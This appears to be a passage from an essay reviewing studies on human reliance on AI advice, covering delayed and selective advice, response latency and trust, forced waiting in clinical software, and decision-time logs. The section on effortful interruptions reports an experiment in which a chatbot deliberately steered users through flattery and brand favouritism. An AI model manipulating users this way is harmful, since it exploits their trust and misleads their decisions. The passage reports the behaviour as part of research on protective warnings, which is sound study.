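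In the first experiment, 80 people could press a key to request advice, and did so for about 27% of the face pairs. They followed the advice more when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically. In the second, the AI's verdict was always visible, but 77 people could request a score for how similar the faces were. They asked for it on 13% of pairs and then agreed with the AI less. Kokje and colleagues think that people ask for a verdict when they are unsure and for a score when they already doubt the verdict. Both kinds of request reflect what the person was thinking beforehand, so it is hard to say how the extra step itself affected them.

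In the third experiment, 86 people first answered on their own and then saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted their answer. Kokje and colleagues conclude from the three experiments that delayed and selective advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. In the third experiment, whether this holds depends on which decisions are counted. The figures below are calculated from the published shares.

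| | Verdict shown with the photographs | Verdict shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts accepted, among those people saw | 28% | 16% |
| Right verdicts rejected, among those people saw | 6% | 41% |
| Final answer matched a wrong verdict, all pairs | 28% | 38% |
| Final answer contradicted a right verdict, all pairs | 6% | 4% |

As the researchers say, overreliance fell and underreliance rose sharply among the verdicts people saw. Over all pairs, the opposite happened. People who answered first ended up agreeing with more of the AI's errors, and fewer of them contradicted it when it was right.

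The reversal comes from selection. People who answered first saw a verdict only when it contradicted their answer, so they rejected more of the verdicts they saw. When their initial answer matched the AI's error, which happened on 26% of the wrong verdicts, they saw nothing and had no reason to reconsider. They knew that a verdict would appear only if the AI disagreed, so not seeing one could have reassured them. This is the same false confirmation that researchers found among pathologists, except that here the AI's agreement was implied.

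The same figures suggest there was little overreliance to remove. People matched the AI's errors on 26% of the relevant pairs before seeing any verdict and on 28% when the verdict was shown from the start. But these percentages are imprecise, because each condition included only three wrong verdicts per person.

### Effort that adds no scrutiny

Some designs require people to do something during the pause, which should make it harder to just wait for it to end. In an experiment described in *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. With no protection, they followed 71.7% of its recommendations. When a second program displayed a warning as the manipulation happened, the figure fell to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the researchers detected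 no benefit compared with no protection.

The researchers suggest that writing may have distracted people from the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that a more demanding interruption must protect people better, since the same warning worked when people did not have to do anything in response.

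Extra time spent on advice does not necessarily go into judging whether it is right. *To Rely or Not to Rely* (2024) tested several ways of presenting a language model's advice and measured how long people spent on the advice relative to their own first attempt at the question. On estimation questions, this relative time was nearly twice as long for people whose advice left them to work out the answer as for those who got ordinary advice. A disclaimer about relying on the model added the least time of the changes tested, yet the researchers found it effective. The times mostly depended on how much work people had to do to extract an answer.

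### Slowness as a cue

Waiting for a machine's answer also affects what people think of the machine. This complicates any experiment that delays the answer by slowing the software, because people may rely on the advice more or less without having thought any more about the case.

*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people. In the first two, participants imagined working in university admissions or sales and rated predictions described as arriving, for example, "immediately" or "after a long pause". They rated slow predictions from an algorithm as less accurate than fast ones, and slow predictions from a colleague as more accurate. The effects were small, at 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations for the algorithm and 0.15 to 0.25 for the colleague. In a later study with sports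 predictions and real incentives, people were also more willing to rely on the algorithm when it was quick.

Efendić and colleagues attribute the difference to people's beliefs about effort. Participants took slowness as a sign of effort in both people and algorithms. They thought prediction was hard for people but easy for algorithms, so effort counted in favour of a person's prediction but not an algorithm's.

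People may think better of a chatbot's answers when they have to wait for them. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used a chatbot for tasks such as writing a slogan or advising a distracted coworker. Its answers began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group. The 2-second group rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than the other groups did. People who waited longer often took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating. The delay did not change how people used the chatbot, judging by logs of their prompts and copying.

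The two results are consistent if people credit a machine for effort only on tasks they consider hard for it, and career advice may seem harder to compute than a sales forecast. The methods also differed. In the first two studies by Efendić and colleagues, participants read about fast and slow predictions and could compare them, whereas Tan's participants experienced one delay and had nothing to compare it with. It is unclear which reaction a clinician would have to a slow fracture label.

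Ordinary use of chatbots suggests that the appearance of work matters more than the length of the wait. In *Worth the Wait*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied a French government website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. A stored answer won 29% of the votes that picked a winner when the site showed it all at once. The same text won 57% when visitors watched it appear as the model wrote it. But among answers that appeared gradually, slower ones had no detectable advantage.

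Tan told Washington Square News (2026), New York University's student newspaper, that someone who wanted a model to seem more powerful than it was "could just make it slow". In a hospital, a delay meant to encourage clinicians to check the label could instead make them more willing to accept it.

Buçinca and colleagues told the people who waited that the AI was processing the image, so some may have rejected its suggestions because it seemed to be struggling. This objection applies less to the experiment by Park and colleagues. If slowness only raised or lowered people's opinion of an algorithm, it should have made them follow both good and bad algorithms more, or both less, but it did neither.

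A cleaner test would make everyone wait equally long for the software's advice but let only half of them see the case while they waited. If that half were better at telling right advice from wrong, the time to think would be the reason, because the software would have seemed equally slow to both groups.

### What a delay costs

A delay applies to every case, but it can only help on those where the advice is wrong. The waiting time spent for each error avoided is

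d / (p × Δ)

where d is the length of the delay, p is the share of recommendations that are wrong and Δ is the fall in the share of wrong ones that people accept. In the meal experiment, p was 25% and Δ was 16 percentage points, so a 30-second delay with that effect would cost 750 seconds, or about 12 minutes, per error avoided. With fracture software that is wrong in 6% of its flags, the same delay and the same effect would cost 52 minutes. For 2,000 flags, clinicians would wait nearly 17 hours in total and accept about 19 fewer false flags.

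The actual time lost would be less if clinicians used the wait to read an X-ray they would have had to read anyway. It would be more if they turned to something else and had to find their place again, which is more likely with long waits.

The delay's benefit could disappear if it also makes clinicians reject more correct advice. When 94% of flags are correct, reducing acceptance of the wrong ones by 16 percentage points improves about 1 decision in 100. Rejecting 1 percentage point more of the correct flags would cancel that gain, assuming both errors are equally harmful. Missing a fracture is often worse than treating a healthy wrist as broken, in which case the delay would do net harm. In the meal experiment, accuracy on correct suggestions fell by an estimated 5 points.

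For these reasons, Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing designs only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. If 30% of the software's "doubt" labels were wrong, a 30-second delay on only the cases with that label would add about 10 minutes per error avoided, again assuming a 16-point effect. But this requires software that can identify when it is likely to be wrong, and Rastogi and colleagues found that extra time on those cases did little unless people also knew why they had it.

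The annoyance that forced waiting causes is harder to estimate. In the meal experiment, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but not more difficult. They liked the forcing designs slightly less, though the differences in liking and trust were not significant overall. People who enjoy effortful thinking did like and trust the forcing designs less. Participants in the experiment spent about 15 minutes on the whole task, and staff who saw the same 30-second message dozens of times a day might be less patient.

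People can also respond to a slow tool by using it less. On the French website, each doubling of the wait for the first answers lowered the chance that a visitor asked a second question by 1.3 percentage points. Hospital staff may have to use their software, but people who have a choice could stop consulting a slow tool, and would then lose its good advice along with the bad. Park and colleagues accept that something like a word processor should be fast, but argue that a slower response may be worthwhile when an algorithm advises on a decision as serious as parole.

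### Why a forced delay spoils the timing record

A hospital that imposes a delay can no longer use decision time to tell who is paying attention. Suppose one clinician accepts every label in 2 seconds without looking at the X-ray, while another takes 6 seconds to read the X-ray and 2 more to compare it with the label and click. The hospital's log measures time from the moment the label appears. If the hospital locks the "accept" button for 10 seconds, the log shows about 10 seconds for both clinicians. If it instead shows the X-ray for 10 seconds before the label, the log shows about 2 seconds for both.

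| | No delay | Button locked for 10 seconds | Label held back for 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician who never looks | 2 s | 10 s | 2 s |
| Clinician who checks | 8 s | 10 s | 2 s |

Either delay makes the two clinicians' decision times identical. When the button is locked, both accept the label as soon as it unlocks. When the label is held back, the careful clinician finishes reading before timing starts, so people who use the wait more fully appear to decide faster.

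Locking the button also defeats the minimum-time argument, which treats a decision as unreviewed if it was made too fast for anyone to have read the case. If Cigna's system had kept each claim open for 30 seconds, no denial could have taken 1.2 seconds, but a doctor could still have signed every one without opening a file. The recorded time would show only that the doctor had time to read, which the software would already guarantee.

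People don't always use all the time they are made to wait. In the first experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, only 15 of the 47 participants said they frequently used all the time they had on a case. The researchers also recorded when participants last clicked an answer, which is more informative than the length of the wait. But the time of the last click can also be misleading, since someone may choose an answer early and keep thinking about it, or click late because there was no reason to hurry.

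A hospital can still test for reliance under any delay by planting errors in the automated advice, provided it does so both before and after introducing the wait and also tracks responses to correct recommendations.
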